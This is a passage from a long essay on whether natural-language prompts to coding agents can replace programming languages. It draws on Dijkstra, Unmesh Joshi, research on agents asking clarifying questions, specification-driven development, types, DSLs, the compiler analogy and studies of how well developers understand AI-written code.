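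Dijkstra argued that formal notation helps because it rules out a lot of nonsense. A formal text only has to obey a few simple rules, and programming languages had already begun to produce error messages for silly mistakes that used to produce wrong answers. English has no such checks, and Dijkstra thought its naturalness came down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". His evidence was the history of mathematics. He said that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that mathematics advanced rapidly once people like Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols for it.

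In an earlier note on programming languages made to look more familiar, Dijkstra worried that the familiar words would mislead someone checking a program who understood the problem but not programming. That person would probably be satisfied once they recognised the problem. The shop's owner is in this position. "Refund the payment" looks right to them because it describes something they do every week.

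Dijkstra also guessed that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They did take more than 40 years to make, but plenty of people now find them easy to use, at least for small jobs. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, thinks Dijkstra would have been wrong to object. Dijkstra had in mind a machine that carries out even obvious mistakes, whereas an agent can question an odd request and writes formal code to produce the result. But the worry about unnoticed nonsense still applies, because nobody can see the voucher mistake by reading the owner's prompt, however clever the machine is.

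Dijkstra's remedy was to be exact from the start. Unmesh Joshi doubts that anyone can be, and in the conversation with Fowler calls this "Upfront Specification Impossibility". Programmers think a bit, write a bit, and look at what they have, and each round changes what they want next. Joshi suspects that people who propose to drive everything through prompts are trying to design everything in advance again. Joshi is happy to hand work to a model once the main concepts have settled names and meanings, because the model then doesn't have to infer what the words in a prompt mean.

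Joshi offers the claim as a practical limit and doesn't prove it, though its name sounds like that of a theorem. People can specify some programs completely in advance, such as one that sorts a list of names alphabetically. The claim is more convincing when making one decision reveals the need for another. For example, the owner might decide to give vouchers back and only then discover that some have expired.

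Clients can often say a good deal early on, though. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came out later. (The timestamps don't show when anybody started coding, so some of the early requirements may also have come from looking at a draft.)

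### What agents can find in the project

An agent doesn't need the owner to tell it what it can look up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, but not the rest.

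Their running example resembles the refund case. A checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the reply got lost, so an agent that does what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like this, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, with five requirements each. The short instructions covered at most two of the five requirements, and none in 39% of the tasks, but an agent could discover all the missing ones by reading the code and records or running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks with the full instructions and 11% with the short ones. For all eight frontier models, the completion rate was between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the short instructions.

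The tasks deliberately give the agent little information, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary prompt fails. They do show that agents can miss an answer that is in the project's files. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 25 failed mainly because the agent made up a rule where the project documented a different one. In another 21, the agent ran a check that printed the problem and then never fixed it.

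Agents also seem weak on the kind of fact the voucher depends on. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents had established before coding with a validated list of what they needed to know. The agents did best on the intent and scope of the request. OpenAI's Codex covered only 42% of the points about the code's structure and about the same share of those about what the data meant.

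### When the agent asks questions

If the answer isn't in the project, the agent can ask the user for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 problem reports from open-source projects and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report. However, the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, rarely asked anything unless the researchers told them to.

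Newer models also gain a lot from asking. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, completed 6% of the jobs from the client's first request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from questions it never asked. Across the nine models, agents typically stopped asking after fully uncovering only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

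Sometimes only a person knows the answer. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) picked tasks that models almost always fail without help. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick. A better model can't work out the cutoff, just as it can't work out whether the owner wants to be generous with vouchers.

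These experiments make the method look better than it is in one respect, because the simulated client knew the complete requirements. The real owner might have to make up a voucher policy on the spot. Even so, answering a question takes less foresight than writing a specification, since the owner needn't have thought of vouchers beforehand. This weakens the claim that you must know what you want before you ask. A good agent can bring up most of the decisions, and the owner then needs enough knowledge of the business to form a sound opinion on each.

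### Learning what you want from a working version

People often can't describe what they want but know it when they see it. If the owner cancels a test order and sees a voucher refunded as cash, they will object at once. Fowler recalls getting told off by a boss in the 1980s for not triple-checking code before compiling it. Triple-checking made sense to the many people who had grown up with punch cards, but on an interactive machine Fowler got further by letting the compiler find the errors. Agents similarly speed up trying a design and correcting it, so it makes less sense to think everything through before the first attempt.

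Many people already work this way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts real sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent's work in detail. Agents broadly did what the user wanted in 87.5% of sessions, according to a model's ratings of the transcripts. That is much better than the benchmark results, although a session can go well and still leave a mistake that nobody has noticed.

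Liu and colleagues also measured how much feedback helps. After each attempt, their simulated users saw what went wrong, such as a customer paying twice, and complained about it. After four attempts, the frontier models had reached 87% of their full-instruction score on the software tasks, but only 57% on the research tasks, where mistakes seldom show up when the program runs. Agents fixed 45% of the reported problems at the next attempt and 15% at the one after, leaving 40% unfixed after both. Most often they fixed the specific case in the complaint without correcting the general rule behind it. If the owner complains that Mrs Patel got £10 too much, they may need to add that the same goes for everyone with a voucher.

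In one comparison, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Li and colleagues tested two cheap models this way, and Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, while the other model's fell from 39% to 13%. They suspect that the agents mixed up their old assumptions with the new answers. Stronger models might cope better, and the comparison tested when to ask questions, not the effect of showing people drafts.

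A draft also teaches the owner only about the cases they try. They will try cancelling an order, but they may not think of clicking twice, or of cancelling when one of two parcels has left. And they can't safely experiment with real customers' money. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes tests of agents on 69 families of system-operations tasks with vague instructions. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was unclear, and cues about how much damage an action could do had little effect. The owner can therefore work out much of what they want from refunds after the first prompt, but they should do it on a practice copy before customers get the feature.

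### Does knowing more help?

People can learn to ask better, according to a small experiment. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people with little prompting experience to two groups of 15. One group spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements, with feedback on what they had missed or got wrong. The other watched a tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT. Before and after the training, everyone wrote prompts to recreate existing programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game or a chatbot that gives travel advice.

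The score averaged the share of requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of features that worked in the result. The group that practised requirements improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, and the other group gained 0.7 points. Half of this score measures the skill that the first group had practised, so the share of working features is more informative. That share rose by 12.7 points in the first group.

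The experiment used GPT-4o, which is old now. When Ma and colleagues gave the same prompts to the newer o3-mini, the first group's overall gain grew from 19 points to 23, and the correlation between the quality of the requirements and the quality of the result rose from 0.71 to 0.80. In this case, at least, good requirements helped more with a better model.

Ma and colleagues also tried an automatic prompt improver, which could supply conventions but not the user's preferences. It would add a message for tied games without being told, but in 51 chances it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. Many participants who didn't know the game Connect 4 forgot about ties, so they neither tested for one nor asked for the message. All the participants had a finished example to copy, so the experiment tested whether they could put requirements into words, while the shop's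 owner also has to decide what the requirements are.

Knowing how programs work seems to help even people who never edit the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) reports a study of 100 students in which achievement in computer science and writing skills both predicted how well students did at vibe coding. Achievement in computer science still predicted it after allowing for general cognitive skills. The study was preregistered, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but it can't show that studying computer science caused the better results.

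Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, even if they have never used Python. Novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of their sessions. Users rated intermediate or above reached it in 28% to 33% of theirs. The user's profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

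If these figures are right, the owner needs little more than a working grasp of refunds, because most of the benefit comes from moving beyond the novice level. But the model judged expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was correcting the agent more often than it corrected the user, so a user may look more expert simply because the session is going well. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but that doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic also has an interest in the results because it sells the agent.

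Other studies disagree about how much programmers' own expertise matters. *Vibe coding* (2025) concludes that it is essential, but studied only people who had it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code, though they understood it less well. These novices were given a task, but the owner must first choose one, which is already difficult.

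Experience may also help developers check code more than it helps them write prompts. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software developers, and watched 14 developers at work. About half of those with eight or more years of experience reported reading every line of generated code thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. People who read carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. These are self-reports, and conscientious people may be more likely to do both. 89% of respondents at least occasionally reworded prompts without knowing what helped, and one developer with 14 years of experience said, "I don't have much AI literacy."

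### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

If requirements matter this much, perhaps a team should maintain the requirements and treat the code as disposable. In specification-driven development, the team keeps a written specification, and an agent generates the code from it. To change the refund policy, somebody edits the specification and has the agent generate the code again. Nobody fixes the code by hand, because the agent would overwrite the fix the next time it generates the code.

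Several of the developers whom Latif and colleagues observed went part of the way. They kept the code but moved their plans out of the chat and into project files with names like PLAN.md and requirements.md. One described listing all the steps of a large project in a plan, then having the agent write and test one feature at a time.

deadneurons, in *English is the new programming language*, defends the full version, in which people rarely need to read code at all, just as they rarely read what a compiler produces. If refunds misbehave, the owner tells the model what happened and what should have happened. The model may write different code each time, but this doesn't matter as long as the code passes the tests and meets the specification.

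The essay argues that specification was always the hard part and that you still have to know what you want. People who expect programmers to stay agree. Jason Gorman, who thinks the future of software development is software developers, says the hard part is "knowing exactly what to ask for" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both sides think you need to understand the problem, but they disagree about whether anybody needs to understand the code.

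The method is unreliable where the specification leaves decisions open. The old code handled these somehow, and customers have got used to the result, but newly generated code may handle them differently. If there are ten such decisions, and the new code independently has a 95% chance of matching the old code on each, it will match on all ten only about 60% of the time. The shop might start keeping delivery charges that it used to refund, although nobody changed the policy. Tests would catch this only if somebody had thought to test for it. The team can add each surprise to the specification, but this makes the specification longer.

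Critics object that a specification exact enough to produce the right program is itself a program. That is nearly true for the refund. An exact English version of the Python function `cancel` needs the same steps in the same order and isn't noticeably shorter. Customers would notice a change to almost anything the function does, so the specification has to include nearly all of it.

The objection fails where a result is easier to describe than to produce. A specification for sorting names can require the output to contain the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. This determines the output for any list without specifying how to compute it, and many different programs satisfy it. If the specification were written in a formal notation, a machine could check a program against it. A specification can also leave out details nobody cares about, such as which file the code goes in, and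 conventions the agent reliably follows. To choose what to leave out, the writer has to know which decisions customers will notice and which ones this particular agent tends to get wrong.

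## What does a programming language give its readers that a prompt does not?

Suppose the shop keeps both the owner's prompt for its refund feature and the Python that the agent wrote from it. A new employee wants to know what happens to a customer's £10 voucher after a cancellation. Neither the prompt nor the Python mentions vouchers, but the Python refunds whatever is in `amount_paid`. The employee can find the answer by looking up where the checkout fills in that field, even if nobody at the shop ever decided what should happen to vouchers.

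A written refund policy would be quicker to read than code if somebody kept it up to date. But code has several advantages, some of which depend on programming languages much more than others.

### A meaning that people and machines share

Imagine that the owner writes, "Refund orders that are cancelled and late or damaged." Does a damaged order qualify if nobody cancelled it? English allows both readings, but Python allows only one:

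```python
if order.cancelled and order.late or order.damaged:
    refund(order.payment_id, amount_due)
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so every damaged order gets a refund, cancelled or not. The owner may not have wanted this, and a tired reader could easily misread the line. But the reader can look up the rule, and the machine follows the same one. Two employees who disagree about what the Python means can settle it in a minute by checking the manual or running the line, but if they disagree about the English, they have to ask the owner, who may not remember.

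The agreement covers only what the language defines. Python defines what subtraction does, but not whether `amount_paid` includes vouchers. The employee has to read more of the program to find that out.

### Types

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a piece of text or an amount in pence. Programmers can use types to state what a function accepts:

```python
def refund(payment: PaymentId, amount: Pence) -> None: ...

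refund(order.id, Pence(500))
```

The last line mistakenly passes the order's number where `refund` needs the payment's number. Both might be long strings of digits, so a reader could miss the error. A type checker compares every call with the declaration before the software runs, and rejects this one. In Java and Rust the compiler does the checking, while in Python it is optional and needs a separate tool. An English comment could also describe what `refund` accepts, but nobody could be sure that every call obeyed it.

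GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) calls types a "shared contract" between developers, frameworks and AI tools. It cites a finding from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) that 94% of compilation errors in model-written code were failed type checks. The figure covers only code that did not compile, so GitHub overstates it by inviting readers to imagine 94% of their failures going away. When Mündler and colleagues forced models to write TypeScript without type errors, compilation errors fell by more than half, but the share of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. The gain was 37% when the task was to repair code that didn't compile. The models were small and the tasks were short exercises, but it makes sense that compilation improved more than correctness, because a type checker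 accepts `Pence(500)` as a refund even when £5 is the wrong amount.

Stricter checking doesn't simply turn crashes into compilation errors, either. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 failed programs that seven mostly older models had written for programming-contest problems in four languages. Rust, which has the strictest compiler of the four, accounted for 23,416 of the 52,669 compilation failures and also for the most runtime failures, 11,038 of 34,057. The models may just have been worse at Rust. Rust also stops a program in some situations where C would continue with a wrong value.

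Types also depend on somebody making the right distinctions. They would have prevented the mix-up in Karpathy's MenuGen only if a programmer had given Google addresses and Stripe addresses different types, and anyone who thought of doing that would probably have anticipated the bug.

### Modules

A comment can state the shop's invariant that all money goes back through `refund`. A module, which is a part of a program with a boundary around it, can partly enforce it. In Java the module might be a class:

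```java
class Refunds {
    public void refund(PaymentId id, Money amount) { ... }
    private void send(PaymentId id, Money amount) { ... }
}
```

The word `private` means that only code inside `Refunds` can call `send`. If a newcomer or an agent calls it from the checkout, the compiler rejects the program. Someone checking whether the shop records every payment made through `send` therefore has to read only that class instead of the whole project. Everyone else can call `refund` without reading its code.

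The protection has limits. New code could still contact the payment company over the internet without using this class. Readers can also ignore the inside of the class only as long as they don't care about anything its interface doesn't specify. In a post about whether models are like compilers, Keles observes that most programs only need memory allocation to work, but a few also need it to be fast, so their programmers look inside the allocator or replace it. The shop's staff might ignore how `refund` works until customers complain that their money takes three days to arrive.

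### Names and diffs

Suppose the shop adds a field that holds only what the customer's card was good for, and an agent uses it to fix the voucher problem:

```diff
-    refund(order.payment_id, order.amount_paid - order.amount_refunded)
+    refund(order.payment_id, order.charged_to_card - order.amount_refunded)
```

The employee can now answer the question immediately from the new name. But no compiler checks that `charged_to_card` holds the amount charged to the card. If the checkout stores £50 there for a £40 card payment, the name makes the bug harder to find. English has names too, and a good glossary would give readers much of the same help. The main advantages of code are that the name appears where the program uses it and that an editor can list every other place that uses it.

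The diff shows that the agent changed one line of `cancel`. Diffs also work on English, and lawyers use them to compare drafts of contracts. They are more useful for code because the other lines still mean what they meant before, so a reviewer can concentrate on the changed line and whatever is connected to it. The reviewer does have to check those connections, because if the agent had changed how the checkout fills in `amount_paid`, refunds would have changed without any edit to `cancel`. If the team instead edited a prompt and regenerated the code, a one-word edit could change any part of the program.

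Agents have not replaced this way of working. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Each pull request is a set of code changes proposed to maintainers.

### Code as a model of the business

Names are central to Unmesh Joshi's case for code. In *What Is Code?*, Joshi observes that language models now easily produce instructions for the machine, but thinks code remains valuable as a conceptual model that people and tools use to reason about some part of the world.

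Joshi sees programming as translation between vocabularies. The shop's staff talk about orders, parcels and refunds, while web developers talk about requests and resources. The programmer connects the two in a new vocabulary, where concepts become types, rules become invariants, and workflows become combinations of functions. Its words need local meanings because the same word can mean different things in different places. The shop's warehouse staff see an order as a box to pack, while its accountant sees it as a sale. Practitioners of domain-driven design, a school of software design, call the area within which a word keeps one meaning a "bounded context".

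Joshi's account of cognitive debt therefore differs slightly from Storey's. For Joshi, the debt arises when a team's code gains terms faster than the team learns what they mean. Generated code may compile, pass its tests and be full of familiar words such as "controller" and "repository", even if the team doesn't know what these words stand for in its own system.

Joshi also argues that programming languages help people think. Rust makes programmers decide which part of a program owns each piece of data, and Go encourages them to divide work into small tasks that send each other messages. One of Joshi's own examples is a tool for actions that start now and finish later, which needed a way to pass the result of one action to the next. Functional programming has a standard operation for this, and Joshi thinks a designer who didn't know it would come up with something awkward.

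While designing a database feature, Joshi found an English description too vague and the Java version too long-winded to show the structure. A single page in a made-up notation, somewhere between the two, made the structure clear and became the basis for discussions and tests. This example supports using exact notation, but it is weaker support for programming languages because no machine could run the notation.

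Only the person who writes the code gets this help with thinking, so Joshi concludes that people should keep writing and reshaping code, at least while they are working out its concepts. Joshi supports this with experience and does not compare people who wrote code with people who only read it.

### The same test in Java and in a DSL

Joshi develops the idea further in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026). A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small formal language for one kind of problem, such as SQL for database queries. Joshi built one for Tickloom, a framework for testing systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The worst bugs in such systems appear only under unlucky combinations of message and clock timing.

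One test has three servers, called Athens, Byzantium and Cyrene. When their copies disagree, the copy with the latest timestamp wins. The test sets Byzantium's clock ahead of Athens's. Bob writes "B" through Byzantium, and then Alice writes "A" through Athens. Her write comes later but gets an earlier timestamp, so the next reader still sees "B" and her update is lost.

In ordinary Java, Bob's write looks like this (slightly shortened):

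```java
var bobWrite = bob.set(KEY.getBytes(UTF_8), "B".getBytes(UTF_8));
cluster.tickUntilComplete(bobWrite);
```

The code converts the text to bytes, starts the write, and moves simulated time forward until the write finishes. In the DSL, the same step is:

```java
s.client(BOB).writes(KEY, "B").expectSuccess();
```

Someone reviewing the Java version has to check that it waits for the servers to start, moves time forward after every operation, converts text consistently, and shuts everything down at the end. In the DSL version, the framework handles all this, so the reviewer only has to check what the test is about: the clock settings, who writes through which server and in what order, and what the reader should see.

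The Java version also never asserts that Alice's write succeeded, while the DSL version expects both writes to succeed. This difference is easy to miss. If her write failed in the Java version, the reader would still see "B", and the test would pass even though no update had been lost. The Java version connects the reader to Athens, while the DSL version doesn't specify which server the reader uses. This shouldn't matter, because a read in this system consults a majority of the servers, but a reviewer has to know that.

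The DSL is written inside Java, so the Java compiler can enforce its grammar. Each method returns an object that offers only the methods allowed next. At the start of a step, `s` offers a choice of client, and only a chosen client offers `writes`:

```java
s.writes(KEY, "B");   // no client chosen, so this does not compile
```

Similarly, nobody can add a step before naming the servers. An agent that makes such a mistake gets an error pointing to the exact line and can correct it without asking anyone. The compiler checks only the grammar, so a scenario with the two clock settings swapped still compiles. Running it would expose the mistake, because the reader would see "A".

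The shop could have a DSL for refund rules:

```python
on_cancel(before=SHIPPING).refund(CARD).give_back(VOUCHER).keep(DELIVERY)
```

The owner could probably read this line. The shop's programmers could also design the DSL to reject any rule that leaves out vouchers. The owner's English prompt left them out, and nobody noticed. But the programmers could add this check only after somebody had thought of vouchers, so the DSL would protect later rules better than the first one.

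### What a DSL costs, and whether models can write it

Joshi warns that designing and maintaining a DSL takes substantial upfront work, but doesn't say how much. For comparison, Al Mazrouei (2025) describes Anka, a DSL for reshaping tables of data. It has 18 operations, and its implementation took about 6,400 lines of code, including a grammar with 98 rules, and 322 tests. Tickloom's DSL avoids some of this work by borrowing Java's grammar and compiler, and agents now make 6,400 lines much easier to produce. Building a DSL still wouldn't be worthwhile for a shop with one refund rule. Joshi recommends trying well-named types and functions first, since these provide much of the benefit without any new syntax.

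Joshi also says that models write DSLs reliably after seeing a few examples. Tests of Anka give this some support. After reading a guide of about 100 lines, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved all ten multi-step tasks in Anka but only six of the ten in Python. Many of the Python errors came from reusing a variable name and losing earlier data, which Anka prevents by making the programmer name every intermediate result. On the ten "hard" tasks, which had complicated conditions and unusual cases, the model did slightly better in Python. The model is old and small, and Al Mazrouei did not test whether people find Anka readable.

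A broader comparison, *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), found much less encouraging results when it tested seven models on 18 DSLs. On average, the languages' own tools accepted 31% of the programs, but only 12% did what the task required. In a language for robot behaviour, many programs were valid but fewer than 1% were correct. The models failed to arrange the robot's actions and conditions in the right structure. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised the average success rate by only 2.4 percentage points. In five of the languages, models gained 16 points when they could look up documentation and use feedback to repair their programs.

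Zhou and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Their DSLs also include specialised notations for quantum computing and analogue circuits, which are much harder than a few methods inside Java. In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, explains that models write a language better the more of it they have seen, so "New languages are actually disadvantaged". Joshi admits that the models had already seen plenty of diagrams and Java code in this style, and wonders how well smaller models would handle a truly new DSL.

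Tickloom is one practitioner's experience with their own tool. Joshi doesn't count the mistakes models made in the Java and DSL versions or measure how long the reviews took. The example explains clearly why a reviewer might have less to check, but not how much time this saves or how many bugs it prevents.

### Are models the next compilers?

Types, modules and names mostly disappear when a compiler turns a program into machine code, and few people mind. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls programmers who used to check the assembly code their tools produced but stopped as they learned to trust the tools. A few specialists still tuned assembly by hand, for instance to get the most out of a games console, but most new programmers never learned it.

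Dash thinks the same may now happen to code. Teams would write specifications, give agents enough context, and enforce tests, including tests by a named person who is accountable for them. Nobody directing the work would inspect the code. Haldar made a similar case in *LLMs are compilers* around 2023, when models still failed many introductory course exercises. Haldar expected them to become as reliable as compilers eventually, and they have improved enormously since.

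Machine code describes what the machine will do more exactly than Python does, yet nobody thinks people should read it, so exactness alone can't be why people must read code. Loss of control isn't a good reason either. Keles points out that a high-level language reduces mental effort precisely because programmers give up control, for example over where data sits in memory. So if people who write prompts still need to read the resulting Python, programmers must have been able to stop reading assembly for some reason that doesn't apply to prompts.

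| | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving meaning | The language defines which results are correct | Many different programs can fit the same prompt |
| Repeating the job | The program behaves as the source requires each time | The program may behave differently each time |
| What people keep and edit | The source code | Usually the generated code |
| Where people trace errors | Almost always to the source code | To the code, the prompt, or a fact missing from both |

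A programming language defines what a program means. If a compiler turned the subtraction in `cancel` into an addition, anyone could prove it wrong without knowing what the shop wanted. But an agent that reads "refund the payment" and refunds a voucher payment in cash has broken no rule of English. Keles imagines a model that never hallucinates and always produces a sensible program for the request. Even that model would have to guess how to handle unusual cases, errors and security, because the request doesn't specify this.

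A model can also make mistakes when its input is exact. *Algorithm-Based Pipeline for Reliable and Intent-Preserving Code Translation with LLMs* (2026) found that models translating directly between Python and Java often changed how a program behaved. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) found that models seldom succeeded at turning source code into assembly, though larger models did better. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they can't make a vague request exact.

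Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives an example that is less convincing than it looks. The security company asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number, and each gave the obvious Python version. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit and C's can't, so the article concludes that the translation changed the function's meaning. But the two functions agree wherever C defines an answer. C doesn't define what happens when such a number gets too big, so it allows any result, including Python's. The translation would be wrong only if the original programmer relied on how a particular compiler handled that case, and, as Trail of Bits acknowledges, nobody could know this from the code alone.

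Compilers preserve only what their language defines. Programs that handle secret keys should take the same time for every key, because an attacker can learn about the key from differences in timing. Most languages have no way to specify this, so security programmers have had to write assembly.

Many people object that models are random, so prompts lack the repeatability of code. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes Martin Fowler, who could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs", but can't store a prompt and count on the same behaviour each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unpredictable parts. For example, the timing of memory clean-up is unpredictable, and programs that do several things at once may do them in a different order each time. Specifications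 and tests can keep models under control in the same way.

Haldar is right that randomness alone is a weak objection to prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still misread the owner's request, and it would then pay out vouchers in cash every time. But Haldar's comparison with memory clean-up works only if people have already defined the result they need. Programmers can tolerate clean-up at unpredictable times because the program should give the same result whenever it happens. With an imprecise prompt, the result itself may vary, sometimes in ways that no test covers.

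Teams that use coding agents mostly keep the generated code, while the prompt often disappears with the chat. They treat the agent's output like code from a programmer rather than machine code from a compiler, which programmers can throw away because they can always produce it again from the source. Joshi wants teams to keep the DSL program so that somebody can edit a Tickloom scenario next month without finding the original prompt. Keeping the code rather than the prompt is only current practice, and some teams already maintain specifications and regenerate their code from them.

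When a compiled program misbehaves, programmers nearly always find the mistake in their source code, and error messages help by pointing to a line. When generated software fails, the error message also points to a line of code, but not to the phrase in the prompt that led to the error.

Trail of Bits describes a crash that one user had with Vendetect, its tool for finding copied code. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself and rewrote that function. The crash stopped, but the tool then produced no output and failed its tests. Vendetect's author knew that the function could never call itself more than a few times, so they kept looking. They found that the crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's computer treated as the same name. Knowing the code helped the author find the cause, although anyone who ran the tests would have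 seen that Claude's fix was bad. This is also a single case involving a model from 2025.

Compilers have also earned trust in a way that a single agent session can't. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, describes production compilers as products of a software community as well as pieces of code. When somebody finds a compiler bug, the fix helps everyone who writes similar code, but correcting an agent that misread the shop's prompt may help nobody else.

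So prompts are not yet source code in the way Fortran was. *I still care about the code* (2025) suggests that a model constrained enough to be predictable might need input that is no longer ordinary language. Dash's proposal already moves partly in this direction by relying on specifications and tests as well as prompts. Where these define everything customers would notice, a team has good reason to stop reading the code. Trail of Bits wants tools that can prove that a model's changes preserve a program's behaviour, which would make it reasonable to stop reading the code for more software.

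Supporters of prompting can also reply by dropping the comparison with compilers. A shop owner who hires a programmer has never had a compiler's guarantee. Most owners never read the code and rely on the programmer to understand it. The comparison with compilers therefore can't show that the owner must learn Python, and it leaves open whether an agent could take over the programmer's role.

### Earlier predictions of the end of code

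Programmers have kept writing code despite earlier expectations that it would disappear. Thoughtworks' *Is a codeless future an illusion?* recalls that COBOL, a language from around 1960, was meant to let business executives write software themselves. In the 1980s, promoters of fourth-generation languages promised to do away with professional programmers. These languages let people describe the report or data they wanted, with less attention to how to produce it. Later, the makers of CASE tools and Executable UML promised that people would draw diagrams and the computer would do the rest.

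O'Reilly describes COBOL as literally an attempt to make programming as simple as writing English. A line of the shop's refund calculation might read:

```cobol
SUBTRACT AMOUNT-REFUNDED FROM AMOUNT-PAID GIVING REFUND-DUE.
```

An executive can read this COBOL aloud and still not know whether `AMOUNT-PAID` includes vouchers. They also can't write the instruction in their own words, because "take off what we've already given back" isn't valid COBOL. Executable diagrams had the same two problems. Each box and arrow needed an exact meaning before a computer could run the diagram, so somebody had to learn the notation and work out the details.

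Current models largely remove the problem of notation. The owner can use their own words, and the agent can read the existing code, follow conventions and ask about vouchers. No COBOL compiler could do any of this. The earlier tools failed to replace programmers partly because they had limits that models don't, so their failure is weak evidence about what agents will do. But it does suggest that people will still have to decide what their software should do, since easier notation never made those decisions for them.

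Thoughtworks' list also leaves out the predictions that came true. Most programmers stopped writing assembly. SQL, usually classed as a fourth-generation language, is used almost everywhere, and spreadsheets let office workers build calculations that once required a programmer. Thoughtworks sells software development, and Joshi reviewed the article, so it isn't independent support for Joshi's view.

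The article's main argument is the familiar claim that an exact enough specification is code. Thoughtworks treats this as true by definition. On that definition, a company that kept only a long, exact policy in English would still have source code, even if nobody there ever read any Python.

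## How well do developers understand code that a model wrote for them?

When the shop's refunds go wrong, the employee who prompted the agent may have to read its code to find out why. Skycak and Joshi both suspect that people who skip the writing understand less, and researchers have begun to test this. In three of the five main experiments, people who used more AI did worse on tests of understanding. In the other two, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

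### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers used to judge understanding by whether a programmer finished a task and how long it took. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out that when a programmer uses an AI assistant, these measures may reflect the assistant's quality more than the programmer's understanding. If an employee adds a refund feature in ten minutes by pasting in generated code, we learn little about what the employee knows.

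What a quiz measures depends on whether people can see the code while they answer. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of 53 people reading AI-generated code, used one quiz without the code and another with it. A quiz without the code partly tests memory, while people who read unfamiliar code quickly can do well on a quiz with the code even if they had learned nothing beforehand.

Another method is to plant faults in working code and ask people to find them. In the shop's `cancel` function, a planted fault might look like this:

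```python
refund(order.payment_id, order.amount_paid + order.amount_refunded)
```

The minus sign has become a plus, so a customer who had already been refunded £5 ends up with £10 too much. Both someone who understands refunds and someone who only remembers typing a minus sign will notice this.

Asking people to extend the code comes closest to real maintenance, but the result also depends on the quality of the original code, so a person with clean code might do well without understanding much of it. Self-ratings are the easiest to collect, but they miss gaps that people don't know they have.

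### Self-written, generated and unseen code

Few researchers have tested whether people understand their own programs. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested this. They then ran such an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers.

Each participant got three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one by hand, solved one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which method, and in what order. Because everyone tries every method in this crossover design, differences in ability between people matter less.

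The participants didn't know they would be tested on their understanding. Once their solutions had passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each one, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participants then looked for the faults without AI or other tools.

| | Self-written | Written with the model | Unseen |
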